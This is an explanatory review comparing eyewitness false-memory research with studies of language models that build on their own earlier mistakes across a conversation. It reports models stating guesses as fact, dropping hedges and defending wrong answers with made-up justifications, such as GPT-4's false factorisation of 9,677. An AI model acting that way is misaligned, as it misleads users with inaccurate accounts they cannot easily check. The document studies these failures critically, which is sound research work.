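Gombos and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Pezdek, Lam and Sperry in which people were more likely to repeat false details from someone else than details they had invented. In the experiment by Gombos and colleagues, students accepted their own wrong answers more often than other people's. These results may not conflict, because only the 2009 experiment compared inventions with actual suggestions. Its participants had read the other people's answers in the first set of questions, whereas the students had not seen them before the final test.

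The result from free storytelling is a particular concern for police work because officers often ask witnesses to describe events in their own words. Warning witnesses that some earlier questions were misleading may not stop them from including details they made up in that account.

### Why an invention persists

An invented answer usually fits what the witness already believes. Someone pressed to name a stolen object might say "a laptop" because burglars often take laptops. A false detail is easier to accept when the witness remembers nothing that conflicts with it. An interviewer's suggestion may conflict with something the witness saw, but a witness's own guess probably does so less often, because the witness can avoid answers that seem wrong.

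People are also especially likely to develop false memories of inventions that help to explain an outcome they witnessed, as Chrobak and Zaragoza found in their 2013 experiments. The prank, for example, explains the counsellor's fall. Rindal, Chrobak and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanisms of eyewitness suggestibility*, found the same for details that an experimenter suggested. People were more likely to report a suggestion freely, and to remember it as part of the event, if it gave a cause for something they had seen. They were less likely to remember it as something they had witnessed when another explanation for the same outcome was available. How plausible an invention seems therefore depends partly on what else the person has to explain. In the boardroom example, the budget dispute similarly gives a reason for the resignation.

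Finally, people may remember a detail but forget where it came from. To invent a prank, a witness may have to picture it, and people tend to treat vivid visual detail as a sign that they saw something. The witness may then mistake the imagined prank for a real one, which is a failure of source monitoring. As weeks pass, the witness may also forget the argument with the interviewer, which was the best evidence that the prank was a guess. Otgaar and colleagues also review fuzzy-trace theory, according to which people forget the exact details of an experience faster than its general meaning. Either account could explain why participants rejected a prank after one week and reported it after eight.

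Picturing an event can increase belief in it even when nobody demands an answer. In 1996, Maryanne Garry, Loftus and others asked people how confident they were that childhood events, such as breaking a window with a hand, had happened to them. People then imagined some of the events and rated them all again. Confidence rose more for imagined events than for unimagined ones among those that had seemed unlikely at first. This effect is called imagination inflation. Pezdek and a colleague argued that very low ratings tend to rise on a second test anyway. Garry and others agreed, but replied that this should affect imagined and unimagined events equally.

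Nobody could verify the childhood events, so Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger studied actions they could check. In their 1998 experiment, people performed simple actions such as breaking a toothpick and imagined performing others. Among the actions they had not performed, people were later more likely to claim they had performed the ones they had imagined. Other researchers found the same effect with bizarre actions such as kissing a vending machine, so implausibility does not necessarily prevent it. Vivid imagery may not be necessary, because people also become more confident that an event happened after explaining how it could have happened or paraphrasing a description of it.

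## How a model's own answer becomes a premise

People who had invented a prank to explain a fall in a video took weeks to start reporting the prank as something they had seen. A chat model can treat its own guess as fact in its next answer, because the guess is already part of the text it works from.

### The rule for the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then calculates new probabilities from the longer text. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, a study of conversations about images, express the probability of a whole answer as a product of these steps. For an answer of three tokens, it is

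P(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ | *s*) = P(*y*₁ | *s*) × P(*y*₂ | *s*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *s*, *y*₁, *y*₂)

The vertical bar means "given". The *y*s are the tokens of the new answer, and *s* is the context when the answer begins, including the model's earlier answers.

In the formula, a sentence from the document and a sentence the model made up earlier are both to the right of the bar, so both can change the probability of what comes next. The markers that open each turn are also in *s*, so a model can treat the two sentences differently, but only if it learned to in training.

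Much of that training consists of predicting the next token in text that people wrote, and people usually build on what they have already written. An investigator who blames poor record-keeping early in a report will probably recommend better records later in it. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to produce the recommendation whether the investigator or the model itself wrote the earlier passage. Later stages of training can work against this tendency, for example by rewarding correct results, and some of the experiments below suggest that they do.

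### An audit that the document never mentions

Suppose a user gives a model a four-page review of a company's warehouse. According to the review, the warehouse changed its stock-control software in March, two supervisors left in May and late deliveries rose by a tenth. The user asks why the warehouse failed its audit, although the review does not mention an audit.

The model replies that the review gives no cause, but that gaps in the stock records after the software change probably explain the failure. The claim that the audit failed came from the user, and the model added the gaps. The word "probably" applies only to the gaps, because the model has accepted without comment that the audit failed.

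In the second turn, the user asks for a short summary of the warehouse's problems to send to a manager. The model writes that gaps in the stock records caused the warehouse to fail its audit, dropping the hedge from its earlier guess. The user has provided no new evidence, but summaries tend to leave out qualifications, and a list of problems normally presents each one as a fact.

In the third turn, the user asks who should deal with the records, and the model names the stock-control team. Both the question and the answer now presuppose that the records have gaps, so neither the user nor the model discusses whether they do. In the fourth turn, three turns after the guess, the user asks what the company should do before the next audit. The model recommends weekly stock counts, barcode scanners in the loading bays and new training for the team.

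These are reasonable remedies for gaps in stock records, so a manager who checks only whether the plan suits the problem will find nothing wrong with it. The manager would have to reread the review to see that it mentions neither an audit nor any gaps. The model also has the review in its context, but the only evidence against its guess is that the review doesn't mention an audit, while statements supporting the guess have built up over three answers.

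The invented model started with a hedge, which many real models don't do. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of the wrong answers examined and 11.1% of the correct ones, so most errors sounded as certain as most correct answers. When models attempted questions that left out what they were referring to, they stated their assumption or pointed out the missing context in only 27 of 471 answers. A guess made without a hedge can serve as a premise from the next turn onwards, with no intermediate step for a reader to notice.

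### Defending an answer the model could have rejected

The best-known early evidence concerns single answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and an older ChatGPT model 1,500 yes/no questions. Equal numbers of questions covered whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" about 96% of the time. It answered 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT answered 39.9% correctly.

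After giving a wrong answer, ChatGPT and GPT-4 always went on to justify it. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and factorised it as 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a separate session whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no. In separate sessions, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false justifications as wrong, and ChatGPT identified 67%. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing, in which an early mistake leads to further mistakes that the model would not otherwise make.

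The separate questions covered only false claims, so a model that habitually answered "no" would have scored well on them. That is unlikely to explain GPT-4's score, because it had wrongly answered "yes" to more than half of the questions about senators and flights. More likely, GPT-4's first word committed it to a position before it had worked out the answer, and it then gave false factors because they fitted that position.

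When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, the models made no errors on the senator questions and far fewer on the other two sets. When GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, about 95% of its answers contained a snowballed claim, because a mistake in an early step affected the later ones. Current models usually reason before they answer and would probably get most of these questions right. Like GPT-4o's replies about German parties, the wrong answers in this study show that a model can make a false claim even when it has the relevant knowledge.

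### One wrong number, kept for the rest of the conversation

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested carry-over between turns with a simple counting task. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, received a ledger one record per message, with its reasoning switched off. Each reply had to include the number of records so far. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 replies.

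Serval then edited one of the model's replies, at least 100 records into the ledger, so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still ten too high 16 to 20 records later. Every record was still in the context, so the model could have counted them again. In a second set of runs, Serval put the correct count in front of each later message, and the model returned to the correct count within two replies in all 20.

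Adding one to the previous number is a sensible way to count, and a person would do the same. The method fails only when the previous number is wrong, and nothing in these runs led the model to check it. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of number, but it isolates the cause well because Serval changed only one figure.

An error may also go unused if no later question needs it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluHard* that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in models' first answers reappeared in later ones, depending on the model. The count in Serval's ledger and the cause of the failed audit differ from most of these references because the next answer depends on them.

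### When the evidence is an image

Jiang and colleagues tested eleven models on 2,000 six-turn conversations about images. The first two questions are about things in the image. The third presupposes something false, such as by asking why an animal is running when the image contains no such animal. The fourth refers back to the false detail with a word such as "it", and the fifth asks for a conclusion based on it. The sixth turn is an instruction to look closely at the image again. Another model, GPT-5, judged the answers, and its judgements agreed well with those of three human experts.

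| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6% | 69.3% | 64.0% | 62.6% | 78.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1% | 61.3% | 59.5% | 65.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 46.7% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 51.0% | 24.3% | 10.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7% | 51.5% | 13.9% | 5.1% | 72.1% |

The first three models in the table did fairly well, but the other eight in the study answered correctly less than 18% of the time in the fifth turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B each rejected the false detail about half the time when it first appeared, but did much worse two turns later, when the question was worded as if the detail were true.

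All eleven models improved in the sixth turn, and nine did better than they had in the first. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the text of the conversation had suppressed the information in the image, but that the models had not lost it. The recovery supports this, but the instruction to look again is also a hint that something is wrong, and the sixth question differs from the fifth. The user also introduced the false detail and kept returning to it, so the decline reflects both the user's influence and that of the model's own answers.

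### Errors that lead to unrelated errors

In the audit conversation and in Serval's ledger, a later answer reuses a specific false statement. A history of errors can also make a model less accurate in general. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect self-conditioning.

Researchers gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They used a history with no errors to measure the effect of conversation length alone.

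Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a total that was already wrong, so the drop came from new addition mistakes rather than inherited ones. One explanation is that models learn how to do a task from examples in the context, and a history full of arithmetic errors provides bad examples.

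Larger models handled long histories well in this test, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, and their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors.

Written reasoning made a difference only in models trained to use it. Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched on were about equally accurate whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may weaken its tendency to continue the pattern in front of it. They also suggest that the model may have approached each turn more independently because the application removed the reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning they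 read did not refer back to the earlier answers.

This result may not extend to harder problems. *Contextual Drag* (2026) put an incorrect draft solution into the context, told the model that the draft was wrong and warned it not to copy the answer. Models still did substantially worse than without the draft. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, their new attempts also resembled the wrong draft more closely than attempts made without it. Two Nemotron models recovered fully when they detected the error themselves, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which also reasons before answering, still did much worse than without the draft.

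The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. A running total requires the same simple operation each time, and a model can ignore its old answers entirely. A wrong draft solution to a hard problem suggests an approach, and a model can know the answer is wrong without knowing which part of the approach to abandon. In the audit conversation, the user never warns the model, because nobody has noticed the error.

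### Two calculations with invented numbers

A little arithmetic shows how carry-over changes the number of errors and their arrangement. All the probabilities in this part are invented.

Suppose a model makes a long series of factual claims. After a true claim, the next one is false 5% of the time. After a false claim, the next one is false 60% of the time. Let *f* be the share of claims that are false in the long run. Each false claim follows either a true claim or a false one, so

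*f* = 0.05 × (1 − *f*) + 0.60 × *f*

Solving this gives *f* = 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%. If a false claim had no effect on the next one, only 5% would be false. The false claims also come in runs. A run has a 40% chance of ending after each claim, so it lasts 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 claims on average.

The second calculation is closer to the audit conversation. Suppose a false premise has a 5% chance of entering at each turn, and the model never drops one. The chance that a conversation contains at least one false premise after *n* turns is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after 10 turns and 64% after 20.

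This figure falls if false premises enter less often or if the model sometimes drops them. If the chance of entry falls by half, to 2.5% a turn, 40% of conversations contain a false premise by turn 20. If it stays at 5% but the model has a 20% chance of dropping an existing false premise at each turn, the figure is about 20%. With these numbers, even an unreliable ability to recover helps more than halving the rate of initial mistakes.

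Both calculations assume that the probabilities stay the same throughout, which is unlikely. A model probably invents more when asked to write a letter or a plan than when asked to correct spelling.

### The same probabilities in real models

The first calculation uses a Markov chain, in which the probability of each new state depends only on the current one. Two studies from 2026 estimated such probabilities for real models.

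In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had Qwen3 models of different sizes write long factual answers without reasoning first, then used Claude with web search to check each claim. On an obscure topic, a model can get several claims in a row wrong even if none of them influences the next. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti looked separately at answers that contained both true and false claims. The figures in the table come from those answers.

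In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) built conversations from separate questions, placed similar questions next to each other, and recorded whether each answer was right. The table shows averages over three open models for two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The last column applies the run-length formula to each row.

| Study | Model or questions | False after a true one | False after a false one | Difference | Average run |
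|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | – | 5% | 60% | 55 points | 2.5 |
| Chakrabarti | Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 5.0 |
| Chakrabarti | Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 3.1 |
| Chakrabarti | Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 2.5 |
| Chakrabarti | Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 2.0 |
| Simhi and colleagues | TriviaQA | 32% | 44% | 12 points | 1.8 |
| Simhi and colleagues | Natural Questions | 62% | 74% | 12 points | 3.8 |

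Chakrabarti concludes that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models, but this depends on the measure. In the smallest model, a false claim is 1.08 times as likely after a false claim as after a true one, and in the largest it is 1.71 times as likely. This ratio rises mainly because larger models make fewer false claims after true ones. The difference between the two probabilities hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, and the runs of false claims get shorter. Even straight after a false claim, the 8-billion-parameter model is wrong less often than the smallest model is after a true one.

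Larger models lose more accuracy over the course of an answer than smaller ones. On one set of prompts, about 11% of Qwen3-32B's claims were false at the start of an answer and about 28% at the end. The figures for Qwen3-0.6B were 63% and 72%. The larger model is still far more reliable at the end of an answer than the smaller one is at the start, but a reader who checks only its first few claims will overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

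Chakrabarti's measurements of uncertainty may also help explain how hedges disappear. When a model began its first false claim, its probabilities were spread over many possible next tokens, a sign of uncertainty. This uncertainty halved within one token, because the rest of the sentence is easy to predict once the model has named a wrong year or person. Some detection tools sample several answers to the same question and measure how much their meanings differ. This method's signal was about 30% weaker for later false claims in a run than for the first.

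To find out whether the later errors were avoidable, Chakrabarti used a larger model to steer the choice of tokens after an answer had started to go wrong. Across six models, this removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. But the steering used information from the larger model, so it may also have prevented errors unrelated to the first one, and the experiment does not show how many of the later errors the first false claim caused.

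The same doubt applies to Simhi and colleagues' main figures, because a model that knows little about a subject will get neighbouring questions on it wrong anyway. They found less carry-over when they shuffled the questions, but shuffling also separates questions that are difficult for the same reason. They therefore ran a better test on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, comparing its answers to the same question after right and wrong answers to the previous one. The difference shrank to about 3 percentage points. For two other behaviours, refusing requests and agreeing with the user, it was between 5 and 20 points.

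The study's closed models gave results similar to the open ones in the main test. A wrong answer raised the chance of another by 2 to 14 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 4 to 10 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are not corrected for difficulty.

Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between an open model's average internal state when it showed a behaviour and its average internal state when it did not. Behaviours with wider angles tended to persist more (a correlation of 0.78), and the researchers describe the model as geometrically trapped. But the results cluster by behaviour, with refusals showing both wide angles and strong persistence. The correlation may therefore reflect the difference between refusals and other behaviours, and it does not show that the angle causes the persistence.

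Real carry-over thus looks much weaker than in the invented example, at least between separate factual questions. A wrong answer about a river is not a premise for a question about a king. When the next answer does depend on the previous one, as in Serval's ledger, the error can persist in every run. The audit conversation is more like the ledger, because recommending remedies for a failed audit requires assuming some cause.

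### Where the parallel with witnesses fails

The audit conversation goes much like the story of the burglar and the laptop, but the causes differ. A witness may come to believe in the laptop partly because the memory of having guessed fades. The model writes confident recommendations in the fourth turn even though the word "probably" from its first answer is still in its context.

Delay itself also has no effect, unlike in the forced-fabrication experiments. GPT-4 defended its wrong answers about prime numbers within the same reply. If a user returns to the audit conversation after a month, the model receives the same text as it would have after a minute, unless the application has shortened it. The number of turns does matter, because each one can add another statement based on the guess.

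The right answer is also more likely to survive than a misled witness's original memory, because the warehouse review is still in the context. Asking a neutral question about the review, without the earlier conversation, might be enough to recover the answer.

For the same reason, it is misleading to say that a model comes to believe its guess the way a witness does. A witness who sincerely remembers a stolen laptop will probably describe it to a second officer as well, but GPT-4 gave 13 as a factor of 9,677 in one session and denied that it was a factor in another.

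## How often earlier answers mislead a model

Serval had to plant the wrong count in the ledger because the model made no counting errors of its own. This kind of experiment shows how an error affects the rest of a conversation, but finding out how often such errors arise in normal use requires examining real conversations.

Huang and colleagues measured this in 150 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 answered the users' messages with the full conversation in its context. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged whether each answer from the second turn onwards was worse because of something in an earlier answer. Its instructions were to flag only clear harm or error and to ignore ordinary continuity. Haiku flagged 104 of 729 answers (14%), in 59 of the 150 conversations (39%).

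| Type | What the later answer does | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | Follows an assumption, story or structure from an earlier answer instead of the user's latest instruction | 39 |
| Code carry-over | Reuses incorrect code, or code in a language the user has since abandoned | 30 |
| Factual carry-over | Repeats a false fact or treats it as true | 27 |
| Reasoning carry-over | Repeats or exaggerates rambling reasoning or habits of style | 6 |
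| Formula carry-over | Misuses a formula from an earlier answer | 1 |

(The published counts add up to 103, one short of the total.)

Only factual carry-over clearly matches the invented budget dispute in the boardroom example, and it accounts for just under 4% of all the answers. In one case, Qwen3, a smaller model, wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels narrated by children. The user then pasted in an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract, and the model included both books in the abstract. Some cases of intent override may also involve an invented premise, but others are failures to do what the user asked.

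Errors from an earlier answer can persist after a user corrects the model. GPT-5.2 wrote code for an Android chart that loaded parts of a library from locations that do not exist. The user said the code was wrong and pasted the proper commands. GPT-5.2 agreed and adopted the commands, but kept the invented locations. When it answered without its earlier replies in the context, it got the locations right.

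The flagged answers were also bunched together. 39% of the conversations contained at least one, compared with the roughly half expected if the answers had been spread at random. This fits the runs of false claims in the previous section, although some conversations may have been harder than others.

### How far to trust the judge

Huang and colleagues read some of the answers Haiku flagged and confirmed that they were real cases. This gives some protection against false alarms but doesn't show how many cases Haiku missed. They also reported that a person agreed with GPT-5 about which of two answers was better in 74 of 80 comparisons, but this doesn't test Haiku's flagging. Haiku's average stated confidence when it flagged an answer was about 0.75.

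Modest errors by the judge would noticeably change the result. If Haiku had wrongly flagged 5% of the clean answers and missed no real cases, the true rate would be about 10% instead of 14%. If it had wrongly flagged none but missed a fifth of the real cases, the rate would be about 18%. These error rates are invented, but neither would be surprising for this kind of task.

The mistakes GPT-5.2 carried over may also not have been its own. The conversations were originally with GPT-4 models, and the paper's main experiments gave GPT-5.2 those older answers as its own history. If the count used the same histories, they probably contained more errors than GPT-5.2 would have made itself.

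### Replacing the earlier answers with filler

Huang and colleagues tested whether carry-over is a side effect of long conversations, in which a model can lose track of what matters. They used the 96 flagged answers of the three most common types. In those conversations, they replaced every earlier answer with unrelated text of the same length, taken from Wikipedia or, for the code cases, from random Python programs. They left the users' messages unchanged and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku flagged none of the 96 new answers.

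Length alone therefore did not cause the flagged errors, and neither did the users' messages, because the control kept both. But the zero does not establish that the new answers were correct. Haiku was looking for faults inherited from earlier answers, and the filler contained almost nothing that GPT-5.2 could plausibly inherit. If GPT-5.2 had made the same factual mistake again because of its training, Haiku should have passed the answer, since no earlier answer contained the mistake.

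Some of the errors may also have disappeared by chance. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and the researchers retested only bad answers, so some would probably have improved on a second attempt even with the original history. The paper does not report a second run with that history, which would have shown how many improved by chance.

### When a wrong answer goes uncorrected

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after an error that nobody corrects. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming problems and questions about geometric shapes. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question. In the other, the conversation already contained the same question and a wrong answer under the assistant's name, and the user asked again without comment. For most problems, the researchers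 used the model's own most common mistake as the wrong answer, so that the error was plausible.

The researchers also asked the models to take a side on 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor their staff electronically. They then presented the opposite side as either the user's view or the model's earlier reply.

| Test | Error or opposite view from the model | From the user |
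|---|---|---|
| Programming: drop in accuracy | 36% | 45% |
| Geometry: drop in accuracy | 37% | 39% |
| Controversial claims: replies that switched sides | 28% | 18% |

The paper's main figures, 38% for maths and 40% for coding, are roughly averages of the two sources of error. Wrong suggestions from the user did somewhat more damage on problems with a correct answer, while the models' supposed earlier replies had more influence on opinions. Without an opposing view in the context, models switched sides less than 5% of the time. The comparison between sources is uneven because, in the programming test, a single wrong suggestion from the user did at least as much harm as an assistant error that appeared in five earlier turns.

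Repeated wrong answers reduced accuracy more than a single one. Nam and colleagues gave three small open models multiple-choice questions from six test sets, with a randomly chosen wrong option as the earlier answer. Accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer, depending on the model, and by 24% to 62% after five.

When the models answered wrongly, they mostly copied the wrong answer planted in the conversation. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, a third of a model's wrong answers would match the planted one by chance. After ten repetitions of the planted answer, between 75% and 99% matched it in the seven open models tested. The answers also became more uniform. After reading a planted answer ten times, Gemma 2 9B gave the same answer in all 50 attempts at each question. Getting the same answer again in the same conversation is therefore poor evidence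 that it is right.

Ability did not offer much protection either. Nam and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how reliably a model solved a problem on its own and how well it did after reading wrong answers to it. GPT-4o, however, rejected false claims about German parties more often when it knew the facts. Repetition may explain the difference, because the correlation generally weakened as the number of wrong answers grew.

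These tests are harsher than most real conversations, since few people ask an identical question five times, get the same wrong answer and say nothing about it. The tests on the three large models were also small, with 43 geometry questions and 50 programming problems per model, and the researchers chose programming problems that the model had failed at its first attempt. The drops are good evidence that an uncorrected error can do serious damage, but their exact size probably applies only to difficult problems.

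### Instructions that arrive piece by piece

People often explain what they want over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages give the numbers one at a time. A language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

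The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, covering programming, database queries, commands to other software, maths, summaries and table captions. Models that received an instruction in pieces over several messages scored on average 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. Information lost in splitting the instructions explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance.

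Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Each model attempted each instruction ten times. Its best attempts were only 16% worse in the piecemeal version, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A gap of around 30 points remained even when the randomness in both the model and the simulated user was set to the minimum.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of this to premature answers. A model that has read only the first message or two fills in missing details with assumptions, offers a complete solution, and then relies on it when the real details arrive. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their answers were about a third longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

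Huang and colleagues give an example from the same set of maths problems. A user wants to know how much a man will earn by selling planks from a tree, and first mentions that the tree is 80 feet tall. Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. It used that volume to work out the number of logs and planks, and arrived at $97.80 instead of $96. The diameter should have cancelled out when the model divided the volume of the tree by the volume of a log. But the invented diameter had led the model to calculate the tree's volume, which the problem didn't require, and a small error in that calculation carried through to every later answer.

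In another test, Laban and colleagues had the user restate everything in one last message at the end of the piecemeal conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 77, but it scored 91 when given the same pieces in a fresh conversation. Because the last message contained everything the model needed, the 14-point gap is a fair measure of how much the earlier conversation lowered its score. The test does not separate the effect of the model's answers from the effect of the user's scattered messages.

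### How much of the drop comes from the model's own answers?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They ran the same piecemeal tasks on five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replaced every earlier answer with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they scored that answer with each task's standard measure, so a mistake counted wherever it came from.

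Blanking the answers raised scores only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving the instruction in pieces had lowered scores by about 0.19 on average, so blanking recovered roughly a seventh of the loss. The replacement's length again made no difference. In a subset of 264 conversations, blanking raised the score by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of the original answer.

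The small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong result, blanking the earlier answers turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Programming scores fell on average, probably because the models lost code they could have built on. A seventh is therefore the net effect of removing both good and bad answers, and the bad ones may cause more than a seventh of the loss.

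Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations in which the piecemeal version had gone worse than the complete one, and blanked one answer at a time. In 64% of them, blanking at least one answer improved the result. This probably overestimates how often a single answer caused the worse result, because results varied between runs and each conversation offered about six chances for an improvement. When the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest interventions, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

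### Newer models

The models Laban and colleagues tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) includes newer models and reuses 414 of the same tasks. The eight models it tested succeeded 91.7% of the time when the instruction came in a single message and 55.4% of the time when it came in pieces. The table compares models from three developers across the two studies. Each cell gives the success rate with one message, followed by the rate with several.

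| Model | Study | Programming | Databases | Software commands | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Laban and colleagues | 97% → 73% | 93% → 46% | 95% → 63% | 92% → 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Chen and colleagues | 96% → 93% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% | 95% → 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Laban and colleagues | 78% → 66% | 94% → 35% | 95% → 33% | 85% → 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chen and colleagues | 97% → 88% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% | 95% → 65% |
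| DeepSeek-R1 | Laban and colleagues | 99% → 71% | 92% → 32% | 97% → 48% | 96% → 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Chen and colleagues | 98% → 95% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% | 98% → 56% |

Programming has clearly improved, perhaps because developers now train models heavily on long coding sessions. The other columns show no consistent progress. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, because Laban and colleagues ended a conversation as soon as the model gave a correct answer, while Chen and colleagues scored only the final answer.

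The database results also look suspicious. Five of the eight models in the newer study solved 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks, although they differ greatly in size and ability. Something in the tasks or the scoring may be limiting all of them. If so, the low scores are weak evidence of how the models handle a conversation.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a user suggests a change and then rejects it. In one task, a user who is buying four bags considers buying two instead, then decides to stay with four. The task is unchanged, but the average success rate fell from 55.4% to 47.4%. Two harmless clarifying questions in the same place lowered it to 51.0%. When a model failed only after the rejected suggestion, its final answer contained the rejected content about 60% of the time. The user supplied this content, so it is not self-generated, but the result suggests that a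 model can treat something as a premise just because it appears in the conversation.

These studies use the same tasks, so they confirm one another less strongly than studies with different tasks would. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) provides some evidence from a different kind of task. It reports a similar drop on questions that require a model to combine several facts, whether models answered from memory or could retrieve documents.

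### Opinions that move as the context grows

A long conversation can also change the views a model states. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases.

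Reading had a smaller effect. Models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions before and after. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, the most of any model, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models searched for material themselves, they changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of their answers. Geng and colleagues think these changes were smaller because the search tool put short excerpts and summaries into the context instead of whole books.

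The models' behavior changed as well as their stated positions. The researchers gave them tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies a view on eating meat. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate. In the persuasion experiments, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on.

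These percentages are not error rates, because most of the questions have no agreed answer and changing a view after hearing an argument can be reasonable. Some answers would probably have changed if the researchers had simply asked twice, and the figures don't account for this. The influence came mainly from another model or from books, although in a debate the model also reads its own arguments. The 28% of replies that switched sides in Nam and colleagues' experiment are better evidence of the effect of a model's own statements, because the context contained only a stance labelled with the model's name.

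### What to expect in ordinary use

The count by Huang and colleagues is the most useful guide for everyday conversations. It suggests that in English conversations of five to ten exchanges, an earlier answer makes roughly one later answer in seven noticeably worse, and that a false fact carries over in about one in 25. The sample is small enough that sampling error alone could put the share of affected conversations anywhere between about 32% and 47%. The researchers also selected conversations with keywords such as "code", "essay" and "investment", so casual chat may differ.

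In the other experiments, Nam and colleagues measured much larger drops, but only after an uncorrected error. Most answers do not follow one, so these drops are not rates for ordinary use. As an invented example, if a model normally succeeds at 80% of tasks, an uncorrected error lowers this to 50%, and one task in ten follows such an error, the overall success rate is 77%. The average user would hardly notice the difference, but someone whose conversation contains the error would be much worse off.

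None of the studies counted how often a user's question introduces a false premise in real conversations, so the rate of cases like the failed audit is unknown. The rate for the newest models is also unknown. Better models should make fewer mistakes that could carry over, but outside programming, the results on piecemeal instructions give little reason to think they recover much better from the mistakes they do make.

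## Whether the model tracks who said what

A witness who reports a guess as a memory has often forgotten where the detail came from. It is less clear that a model makes the same mistake, because its context marks which turn each sentence belongs to.

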